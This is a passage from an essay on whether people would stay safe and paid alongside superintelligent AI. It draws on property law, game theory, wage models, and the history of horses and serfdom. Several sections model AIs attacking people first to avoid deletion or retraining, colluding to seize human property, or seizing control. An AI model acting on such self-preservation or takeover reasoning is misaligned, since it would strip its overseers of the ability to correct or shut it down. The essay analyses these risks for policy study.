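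Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for driving a car, but it is harder to maintain in war. In February he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Borretti makes the same argument about competition, though Amodei opposes the outcome Borretti predicts. Amodei has also said that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, but he has not said how much of the work it could safely do. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

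*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all. It also quotes a September interview in which Amodei said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. Kokotajlo would go further and let everyone vote on the values of the few AIs that matter. Those AIs' instructions might then include rights and a share of the profits for every human. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his group proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

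Spreading power makes a single dictator less likely, but it also leaves more rivals, and rivalry would push leaders to hand decisions to AI. To avoid both dangers, the rivals would have to agree on what to leave to AI and be able to check that the others were keeping to the agreement. Kokotajlo wants more research into devices that would let the United States and China verify what each other's chips are doing. He thinks it would be relatively easy to track where the chips are and whether they are switched on, but telling what they are computing probably needs more work.

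## The case that property and law would protect people who are not needed

Rivals who cannot conquer one another need some way to settle who owns what. If powerful AIs, or their owners, used property and contract law to do this, the same rules might protect everyone else, including people whose work nobody wanted. A person's safety would then depend on owning something under laws that everyone powerful had a reason to keep, rather than on being productive.

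### Living on claims that others honour

Some economists compare living alongside very capable AIs to retiring abroad. A pensioner choosing a country wants low prices and laws that stop people from robbing him. He cares little whether the locals share his values, and he gains nothing if they are weak or stupid. If AIs became far more capable than people, people would be in his position, with savings but few skills to sell. In a rich enough economy, modest savings might buy a comfortable life. These economists conclude that AIs' respect for a shared law matters more than their having the right values.

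Many people already live on claims that others honour. Norway's oil fund owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and thousands of foreign companies pay it dividends although they do not need Norwegians or fear Norway's army.

AIs might respect the property of people they don't need because they would have property of their own. Suppose many AIs own factories, lend to one another and sign contracts that run for decades. If some of them seized the savings of people too weak to resist, the others would wonder whether their own property was safe. An AI that expected newer models to outclass it would have a particular reason to object, because those models could later do the same to it.

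Even a weak fear of this kind could protect people who own little. Suppose people own a fraction x of all property, the AIs own the rest in equal parts, and the AIs could seize the human share and divide it equally without losses. Let p be the chance that an AI later loses everything because of the precedent. With n AIs, each can expect (1 − p)/n of all property if they seize the human share and (1 − x)/n if they don't, so it should refuse if p is greater than x. A risk of just over 1% is enough to protect people who own 1% of everything, but the risk has to exceed 50% if they own half. Since people start out owning everything, they would be in most danger early on, while they were still rich.

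The comparison with pensioners is weak because workers tolerate paying for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and because pensioners have votes and children. An AI will never become an elderly human, though it might become obsolete. The value of p would be zero if it were certain that only humans would ever lose their property.

### A game between people and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a formal case for sharing a legal system with AIs. The argument concerns AIs that have their own goals and might win a war against humanity, but can't be sure they would. The law currently treats an AI as the property of the company that owns it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to delete it, and an AI that expects this has good reason to attack first.

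In the model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers measure how much of what it wants each side gets.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects to be deleted. A treaty would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear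 the complaint.

People could instead promise never to delete an AI, while still making it work for them. In the model this can keep the peace, with 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people, but only just. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the promise would work. An AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would lose something by keeping it and gain nothing. People would have the same reason to doubt promises from a much stronger AI.

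Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies already do. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, for example, and a court could enforce the deal. Each completed deal is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it could have by attacking.

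That count leaves out impatience. The paper suggests that impatience would generally just mean more deals before trade won. But if the AI is impatient enough, trade never wins. If δ is Thompson's discount factor from one deal to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the AI has to value next year's goods at about 80% of today's or more, as most investors do. With one deal a year, it has to value them almost as much as today's.

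The reward for attacking also stays at 5,000 forever, but a real winner could put the captured land and factories to work. Trading with people would therefore have to earn the AI more than it could earn by owning everything itself.

Even when trade is worth more, it is the best choice only for a side that thinks the other is likely enough to trade too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 and the AI must decide once and for all, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help here as well, by showing them that people meant to trade.

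### How much a strong AI would concede

War also destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to settle. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect an average of 40% of the original total from fighting, and both are better off with any settlement that gives them more than that.

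By the same calculation, people could expect much less from a far stronger AI. Suppose it has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources. It can expect to get about 98% of resources by fighting, so it has no reason to leave people more than about 2%. Eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would cover about 4% of the world's land, twice that share. Two per cent might be plenty once the AI's economy had grown enormously, but people would have to survive until then.

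People could get better terms from AIs by making a war more damaging for AIs to win. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose, since losing those chips would hurt AIs more than people. This is a threat rather than a legal protection, and an AI that anticipated it would try to disable the system first.

The paper accepts that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could win while losing almost nothing, or protect people who had nothing to offer. At first people could sell land, minerals and computers. Once these were sold, people would have only their labour, and the paper relies on comparative advantage to keep that valuable. So although the model is about law, it mostly explains why an AI would spare people who were useful to it.

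Someone who rented out his land instead of selling it could still have something to offer, but only if his tenant respected his title to the land. An AI strong enough to ignore the title might still respect it for fear of how other AIs that own property would react. The model cannot represent this, because it treats all AIs as one player. The paper's defence is that a million copies of one system, with identical goals and good coordination, would in effect be a single decision-maker. That may be true, but such an AI would have no other AI owners to fear, and so would lose this reason to respect the title.

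### Voters who own very little

Most people own too little to retire on. Property law would protect what they have, but they would also need a government willing to redistribute wealth. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, an essay on the Institute for Law & AI's site, expect democracies to do this. Voters do not want to starve, and if AI displaced most workers, the people demanding help would be a majority.

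They reject the comparison between a state funded by taxes on AI and one funded by oil. In the original theory of the rentier state, the money comes from abroad, and few citizens have to work to bring it in. A government that taxed private AI companies would depend on the citizens who owned them. Those owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, which would put the government's revenue at risk, as a strike does today. Redistribution could also spread ownership, because people could buy shares with the money they received.

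How safe people would be depends heavily on who owns the AI. The owners could be the government, a few competing companies, many users of cheap models, or even the AIs themselves. Goldstein and Salib think people would be fairly safe even if one private company owned all the AI, because a democracy could easily seize the company and share out the proceeds.

In that case, votes protect people by overriding somebody's property rights. The company would also be easy to seize only if it could not defend itself, and Forethought's scenario of a chief executive with a secretly loyal robot workforce shows how it might defend itself.

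The essay uses a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why votes might last. A rich elite that fears revolution can promise to pay higher taxes, but the poor know it may break the promise once the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because the right to vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolt impossible, an elite would no longer need such promises. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also put powerful weapons within ordinary citizens' reach, and that poor AIs might want redistribution too. But relying on widely available weapons would be dangerous, and AIs that wanted a share of the wealth might settle for one that went only to them.

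### When seizure does not stop production

A state that seizes property usually suffers for it, because people then work and invest less. Borretti objects that obedient AI would remove this penalty. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, he compares AIs to bees: "the state takes the honey, the bees get right back to work."

The objection is strong when the AI is obedient. AIs that owned property and worked for their own purposes, like people, would have reason to stop investing if a government might take the results. In that respect, property law would be more secure with independent AIs than with obedient ones, though people would then have to worry about the independent AIs themselves.

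Even if machines obeyed every order, the people in power would still have one reason to respect property, provided there were many of them. Ministers, judges and generals own houses and stocks too, and a state that could cancel a stranger's ownership could cancel theirs. They might agree to rob the public once, but each would have to trust the others to stop there. A single ruler whose robots obeyed only him would not have to worry about losing his own property this way.

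New regimes have sometimes broken their predecessors' promises even when doing so hurt them. In 1918 the Bolshevik government cancelled the debts of the Russian state it had overthrown, and more than a million French savers lost money. The decision made it much harder for the Soviet state to borrow abroad, but its leaders accepted that. An AI-run economy might have even less need to borrow.

### Comfortable, but unable to resist

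Other critics think economists pay too much attention to efficiency and too little to whether people can protect themselves. These critics care about autonomy, which they define as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others are hostile. An arrangement can make everyone richer while leaving one side unable to cope if the other turns against it.

Critics point to America's trade with China. Moving factories there lowered costs but left even American military suppliers dependent on Chinese parts. The usual reply is that trade makes war expensive for both countries. The critics answer that the dependence is unequal, so the threat of cutting off supplies gives one side more power than the other.

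Somebody living on dividends from an AI economy would be in a far more unequal position. He might get richer every year and have no reason to complain until the companies stopped paying. He could not then grow his own food, go on strike or fight. Dependence is not fatal by itself, since most people in cities already depend on strangers for food and water. But those strangers depend on others too, and anyone who cut off a city's food would soon lose what the city provided.

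The same critics observe that law relies on punishing crimes even when the punishment costs more than the crime did. If a court pursued thieves only when it expected to make a profit, thieves would learn to steal small amounts. Similarly, AIs that fined another AI for robbing a person would have to get into a dispute with a powerful AI on behalf of someone who could give them nothing. They might do it to maintain a general rule against theft, but only if they thought the rule protected people.

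### Whom the law would cover

Legal systems have often protected trade among insiders while denying protection to others. Courts in the American South enforced contracts for the sale of enslaved people, who could not themselves own property or sue. White merchants had little reason to fear for their own contracts, because the law drew the line by race and they knew it protected them. Settlers carefully recorded their own land deeds while taking land from native peoples.

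An example in Salib and Goldstein shows that robbing one group can frighten others. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, since they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The Inquisition continued the seizures even though they damaged Portugal's trade.

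Foreign merchants had reason to worry because their money was tied up with the victims' money. People might be safer if AIs lent to them, rented from them and co-owned companies with them, because robbing people would then also harm some AIs. But careful thieves could pay off the AI creditors first and take only what was left.

How AIs worded the rule would matter too. Any AI that expected to become outdated would fear a rule that took property from anyone no longer useful, but none would fear a rule that took it only from humans, and AIs could easily tell who was human. The distinction might be less clear if some people had merged with machines or existed as software copies of human minds. Some AIs might then worry that the rule would apply to them.

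How well the law would protect human property also depends on the number of independent AIs. A single AI, or a group of copies with the same goals, would have no rivals to fear. Kokotajlo expects about ten AIs to lead, and ten could meet and agree to take human property just once. A very large number would find such a deal hard to arrange and even harder to trust. But if the ten were far stronger than the rest, the weaker AIs' objections would do little to stop them.

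People would write the first laws and could make them harder for AIs to change. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, anyone with enough computers could create a majority. They suggest capping AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs may copy themselves, and putting many of these rules in a constitution. The earlier paper also proposes barring AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight, and punishing violations with fines or a loss of trading rights.

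AIs would have a reason to obey the law as long as human police and soldiers could collect fines from them, or at least inflict losses on those that resisted. Once only AIs could enforce the law, people would have to rely on other AIs' self-interest, or on training that had made the enforcers care about the law for its own sake. Respect for the law would then be one of the values that developers had to get right.

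## Whether human work could pay for human upkeep

People who could still earn a living would depend less on the law to protect them. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on comparative advantage to explain why human work would still be worth buying. The principle is sound, but it shows only that trade can leave both sides better off than they would be on their own, not that people would earn enough to survive.

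### What comparative advantage guarantees

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big* explains the principle with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. One of them, Freedonia, is faster at making both.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in all. With trade, Sylvania makes only hot dogs. It makes 45 in 45 hours and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, or 25 hours in all. Both countries end up with as much food as before, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

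This works because Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, both do better.

The calculation includes hours of work but not what workers need to stay alive. If the Sylvanians needed 40 hot dogs and 40 buns to survive those 45 hours, they would go hungry with or without trade.

It also assumes that Sylvania could support itself without trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that David Ricardo, the economist behind the principle, was thinking of trading partners who could refuse a deal and look after themselves. A person with no land cannot go back to baking her own buns. If Freedonia could conquer Sylvania, it might gain more by taking the bakeries than by trading, as European settlers often did by taking land from Native Americans.

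The example also assumes a fixed number of workers. Freedonia buys hot dogs because its own people have limited working hours. If it could manufacture more workers, it would never pay Sylvania more for a hot dog than it would cost to have a new worker make one. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. To pay for the light that falls on the Earth, people would have to use it to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with the same light.

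### Adding upkeep and more machines

Suppose a woman can cook 50 meals or pack 100 boxes in a day, and a robot can cook 100 meals or pack 1,000 boxes. The robot is twice as good at cooking but ten times as good at packing, so she should cook. If she makes 50 meals, the robot has half a day free to pack another 500 boxes.

While robots are scarce, she can make a decent living this way. If customers pay 10 cents for each box packed, the extra boxes bring in $50 a day, and an employer could pay her nearly that much. But a robot earns $100 a day at that price and costs only $20 a day to build, power and house, so owners build more. Competition lowers the price of packing to 2 cents a box, at which a robot earns only what it costs. The extra 500 boxes are then worth $10. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and she and the robot's owner would both gain from a deal at $9 a day, but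 she cannot live on that if food and rent cost her $15.

More generally, let m be the fraction of a robot's work that a person can do in her best job, c the full daily cost of a robot, and u her daily upkeep. Once owners can build as many robots as they like, she can support herself only if

m × c ≥ u

In the example, m is 0.5 and c is $20, so she can earn at most $10. That limit falls as robots get better, which lowers m, or cheaper, which lowers c. Cheaper robots should also make food cheaper, which lowers u, so her prospects depend on whether her upkeep falls as fast as her wage.

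Land may keep the cost of human upkeep from falling fast enough for human work to cover it. A human body runs on about 100 watts. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and solar panels on that much ground would supply about 20,000 watts, averaged over day and night. To outbid an AI for that land, a person's work would have to be worth more than the work of all the machines that could run on 200 times the power her body uses. Food made in factories would need much less land, which would narrow the gap. But engineers can reduce the energy a machine uses far more easily than the food a person needs.

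### What happened to working horses

Horses needed upkeep too, and their owners could eventually replace them with mass-produced machines. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay, describes how new technology at first gave English horses more work, and did so for most of the nineteenth century. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. In early 1830, 29 ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester, but by 1833 only one did. But trains also brought far more goods to stations, and horses carried them the last few miles. The number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

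Engines small enough for a car or a tractor could do nearly everything a horse did. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark adds that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it "did not pay for their feed".

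*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. In 1915 the country used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed its horses and mules. By 1960 it used 5 million, and farmers had turned the rest over to growing food and fibre for people. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the number of horses still fell. The other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling and the farmer's time, may not have fallen as much.

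Few of the animals went straight to slaughter. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites government figures showing that inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. Many farmers kept their old animals out of attachment. By 1956 the share had risen to about 49%, mostly for dog and cat food. The population presumably fell so far because owners stopped breeding replacements.

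The comparison with horses fails in important ways. Horses owned nothing, could not vote, and never chose to work for their owners. In *What About The Horses?*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) adds several economic differences. One is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI will be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. That difference is real but isn't enough to protect wages. The robot in the example was ten times as good as the cook at packing and only twice as good at cooking, and she still could not earn enough to live on.

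Tabarrok's other points are stronger. A farmer, unlike a horse, can drive a tractor and grow far more food with it. New technology should keep raising human productivity in this way as long as a person working with machines produces enough more than the machines would alone to cover the person's upkeep. People also own the AIs, at least for now, and can spend the profits on things that other people make. The history of horses is therefore good evidence that wages can fall below upkeep, but poor evidence about what would happen to people who own shares or can vote for a pension.

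### Whether people would trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do a lot of work people would happily pay for, such as cleaning pipes or spotting leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria, so even at $5 a day they would cost less than a human cleaner. In her view, we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas an AI could tell us.

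She adds that even a creature with no skills can sell something if it can talk. If ants understood an offer of honey in the garden, they could leave the kitchen, and people wouldn't have to poison them. People could likewise agree to move off an AI's building site. That might save their lives, but they would be paid only once or a few times, while they would need food every day.

Other animals have gained little from being able to communicate with humans. A sheepdog understands its instructions and works for food and affection, but its owner decides whether it breeds and when it dies. Ants paid in sugar to clean would have a job only because nobody can yet build a crumb-sized cleaning robot for less than the price of the sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would have no such gaps in its technology, because it could build something cheaper than a human for any task.

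Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything people do at some point. She replies that AI could become very powerful well before then, and that people might keep many small niches in the meantime. That seems right, so it matters how soon an AI would take control.

### What economists' models predict about wages

Economists have modelled what happens to pay when machines can do all human work. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for a country's output:

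Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

L is the number of workers, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. That wage is a × Y / L, where Y is total output and a is labor's share of it. Barnett treats AGI as a huge increase in L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI multiplies the number of workers by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If it also builds 100 times as much physical capital, wages fall by only 37%, because land is then the only input that hasn't grown. A 58% improvement in technology would offset that 37% fall.

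Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation could keep wages up for many years but not forever. If productivity grew by even 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, which is hard to believe. Once innovation slows, the scarcity of land lowers wages again. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below the cost of survival for long, because workers died and those who were left could ask for more. With AGI, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running an AGI, which might be much less than a person needs. Barnett guesses, without deriving it from the formula, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

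Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. If enough tasks always stay out of reach, wages can keep rising forever. But human brains are finite, so there may be a hardest task. In that case, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse.

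Their model also gives a reason to take little comfort from rising wages. For a given stock of capital, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them as machines take over more of the work. But in one simulation, AI automates a large block of work so quickly that wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up, because many harder tasks still need people. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that human work was no longer needed.

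*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) has the most hopeful result. It assumes that AGI can do all work given enough computing power, which is limited but keeps growing. AI eventually does all the jobs that are essential to growth, such as producing energy, though people may work alongside it. Other jobs, such as hospitality and crafts, might be left entirely to people. In both cases, a worker can earn at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. The same limit applies in the robot example, with robots in place of computing power, but here it does not keep falling, because each unit of computing power stays just as valuable as the supply grows.

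Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so their total wages must be at least that much. Workers' share of national income would still shrink towards zero as computing grew. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, while a human brain manages perhaps 10¹⁸ at most. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

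However, the zone would need land, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with AGI for land or other scarce resources. He doubts the damage would be large, since AGI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also shows that even if it could not, the combined total of wages and land rents would rise. Landowners would benefit, but a tenant with only her labour to sell could still lose out, which is the possibility that worries Barnett.

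The disagreement is mostly about how scarce land and energy would become, and how soon. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed Restrepo's paper on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell gives a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin stays agnostic. Benzell and Barnett give estimates that are very hard to reconcile, and neither has data from an economy with AGI.

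More recent models mostly deal with AI that replaces some workers and helps others. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI can raise the average wage while cutting labour's share of income, provided that AI is a good but not too close substitute for workers. That could describe the next few years well, but we can infer little from it about a superintelligence, which would be about as close a substitute as anything could be.

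Low wages would not have to mean poverty. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett argues with Besiroglu and Erdil, co-founders of the job-automation company Mechanize, that full automation would probably make most people much better off, because they would also have income from investments and other sources. The argument is plausible if people keep their property and governments keep paying benefits, but it gives no independent reason to expect either.

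### Work that only a human can do

Some work might survive because customers want a human to do it. Korinek and Suh call such jobs nostalgic and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough work for people. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their money on goods and services whose value depends on who provided them, much as 40% of the American workforce once left farms for factories and offices.

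Restrepo is less sure that a human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. But some customers care more about having a human do something than about how well it is done. People still watch human chess players, for example, although a chess program on a phone could beat any of them.

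Horses have kept a few jobs of this kind, such as racing and giving children rides. Olmstead and Rhode note that the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, almost all kept for recreation, and that more of them lived on farms in 1999 than in 1960. They did well because people had become rich and liked horses.

Human performers and carers would also need rich customers who liked them. If human owners controlled an automated economy, they could easily afford to hire them. Suppose keeping everyone alive took 1% of the economy's output. Owners who received nearly all the income could cover this by spending slightly more than 1% of it on human work. But each owner would have limited time for concerts and massages. If a million owners each hired 100 people, they would employ just over 1% of the world's population. Everyone else would have to live on what those employees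 spent, or on welfare. Wider ownership of AI would create far more customers for human work.

An indifferent superintelligence would not pay extra for work just because a human did it. People could still sing and cut hair for one another, but if the AI owned the farms and power stations, they would have to buy food and electricity with something it wanted.

### How far AI still relied on people in 2026

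Employment among people of prime working age was near its all-time high in 2026, according to a summary of *What remains scarce after AGI?*, an interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell published that June. This is good evidence that AI had not yet made human labour worthless, but weak evidence about how long people would stay useful. The number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, about seventy years after the railway put the Liverpool and Manchester coaches out of business, and had fallen by more than a third by 1924.

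Anthropic, which sells AI and has no obvious reason to play down its effects, does not expect wages to collapse by 2030. In the most extreme case in its *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI raises national output by 32% by then, and wages for mental work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. More people move into other jobs, where wages grow faster than they otherwise would. If that is roughly right, there will still be demand for human electricians and nurses for some time after AI has begun to compete with accountants.

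AI also still depends on people to mine copper, build data centres and repair power lines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a transition in which some of the workers whom AI can replace find jobs helping to build it. They would stay employed during the transition, but their wages follow the price of AI, so they would earn less if that price fell.

Replacing physical workers requires robots, which take time to build. The world had between four and five million industrial robots in 2024 and was adding about half a million a year, most of them fixed arms that repeat a few movements. About 3.5 billion people have jobs. Suppose factories instead made robots that could each replace one worker, starting at half a million a year and doubling output every year. They would need about thirteen years to make enough to replace everyone. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced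 four people, they would need about eleven.

Tractors spread slowly on American farms. Only 3.6% of farms had one in 1920, and 23% in 1940. Many farmers kept horses alongside their first tractor because early models could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. A superintelligence could probably design better robots and factories much faster than tractor makers improved their machines. But it would still depend on people until those factories were running, unless enough capable robots already existed when it took control.

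## When rulers bound workers to the land and when they removed them

An AI that still depended on human workers might stop them from leaving, as landlords in much of Europe did for centuries. Such bondage would suggest that the ruler badly needed people, and it should end once the ruler no longer did. Scholars have linked forced labour to a shortage of workers since at least the 1830s, but the link is not a simple one. Other landowners wanted the land but not the people on it, and removed them.

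### Why empty land produced serfs

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar asked why Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years between 1492 and 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden. It could not pay for its army out of taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected the peasants there to support them. But in 1552 Russia began to conquer the Volga valley, and many peasants moved there for the better soil, leaving the soldiers with too few people to work their estates.

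The family on the manor grows ten sacks of grain and needs six to live. If good land is free, they can farm for themselves and keep all ten. No landlord can hire them for less, and one who pays ten has nothing left over. He gets the four sacks they don't need only if the law stops them from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist at once, though any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so it had few idle landlords. Russia kept the free land and the landlords but took away the peasants' right to move. As late as the early nineteenth century, Russian novelists told readers how many "souls", or male serfs, a landowner had, and seldom mentioned how much land he owned.

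Suppose the country then fills up. Every good plot is taken, one more worker adds only seven sacks to the harvest, and landless men compete for jobs at that wage. Domar's test for whether an owner will free a slave or serf is

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

Here Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf is the free worker's wage, and Ws is the slave's upkeep. If a slave's upkeep is six sacks and a free worker produces two sacks more than a slave, an owner who frees a slave and pays him a wage of ten spends four more sacks to gain two. At a wage of seven, the owner spends only one more sack to gain the same two. Domar wrote that slaves in a crowded country "become free provided they stay poor".

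Capable machines would lower wages, just as a large number of new workers does. On Domar's reasoning, a ruler with plenty of machine labour would have no reason to keep serfs. This supports the claim that superintelligence would not bring serfdom back. But the poor in Domar's crowded country could still earn their upkeep, and his paper doesn't deal with a worker who adds less to the harvest than he eats.

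Domar also didn't think empty land was enough to cause serfdom. Somebody had to be able to force the peasants to stay, and he left that to historians and political scientists to explain.

### The trouble with the Black Death

Serfdom kept declining in England after the plague of 1347–1351, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans. By Domar's hypothesis, it should have revived, because the plague left a great deal of land and few people to work it. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help here. He suggested that landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to hire other landowners' peasants. He also wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers, but English wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

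In much of eastern Europe, meanwhile, landlords tightened serfdom over the following centuries. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that a shortage of workers could not explain serfdom if the same shortage had opposite results in different places. He thought the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how the same shortage could have both results. In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which stand for guards, friendly courts, confiscated papers and anything else that makes a job hard to refuse. How much force he uses depends on the size of

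P × x − u

where x is what a worker produces when the work goes well, P is the price it sells for, and u is what the worker could get elsewhere. A shortage of workers raises the price of grain, so each worker becomes more worth coercing. It also improves what runaways can find on empty farms and in towns that are short of labour. An employer gets less effort out of somebody with a good alternative, so he has less to gain from forcing him to stay.

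Suppose a worker's harvest is worth 10 and he could earn 6 elsewhere, a difference of 4. If a plague raises the harvest's value to 14 but his alternative only to 7, the difference grows to 7 and employers use more force. If his alternative instead rises to 12, the difference shrinks to 2 and they use less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe's towns gave peasants somewhere to go. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western buyers kept up the price of eastern grain.

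Two studies of eastern Europe support this. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, used a 1757 tax register to compare 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. All the villages were under the same laws and crown, so differences between states cannot explain the results. Where there was more land per worker, landlords generally demanded more forced labour, although the effect was modest. Because the data cover only one year, they can't rule out that harsh landlords had driven people away and so created the labour shortage themselves.

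Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, avoided that problem by studying Estonia, where three plagues between 1605 and 1712 killed far more people on some estates than on others, more or less at random. On estates that lost more people, landlords later demanded more work from the survivors, especially where serfs had few alternatives. German-speaking landlords, who also dominated the towns, helped one another recover runaways. Denmark brought serfdom back in 1733 to stop farmhands from moving. Jensen, Radu and colleagues, in *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, found evidence that this sharply lowered farmhands' wages compared with those of other workers.

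Some political scientists think the size of the population loss matters too. They argue that serfdom in German-speaking Europe declined most where the plague had killed the most people, because lords became so desperate for workers that they could not stop poaching them from one another. This is hard to reconcile with Estonia, where the plague of 1710–1712 killed an estimated 57% of the people and the landlords still cooperated with one another.

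So a shortage of workers led to bondage when landlords could cooperate and workers had nowhere better to go. If an AI still needed human workers, and it had no rivals or its rivals agreed to send runaways back, those workers would be in the position of the Estonian peasants rather than the English ones.

### When sheep paid better than tenants

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer whose worker escapes is left with nothing, but a real landlord still has the land. Suppose twelve families each pay him four sacks of grain a year, or 48 in all. A single shepherd, who needs six sacks to live on, could run sheep over all twelve plots and produce wool worth 90 sacks. That would leave the landlord with 84 sacks after feeding the shepherd, so he would gain 36 sacks a year by evicting the families.

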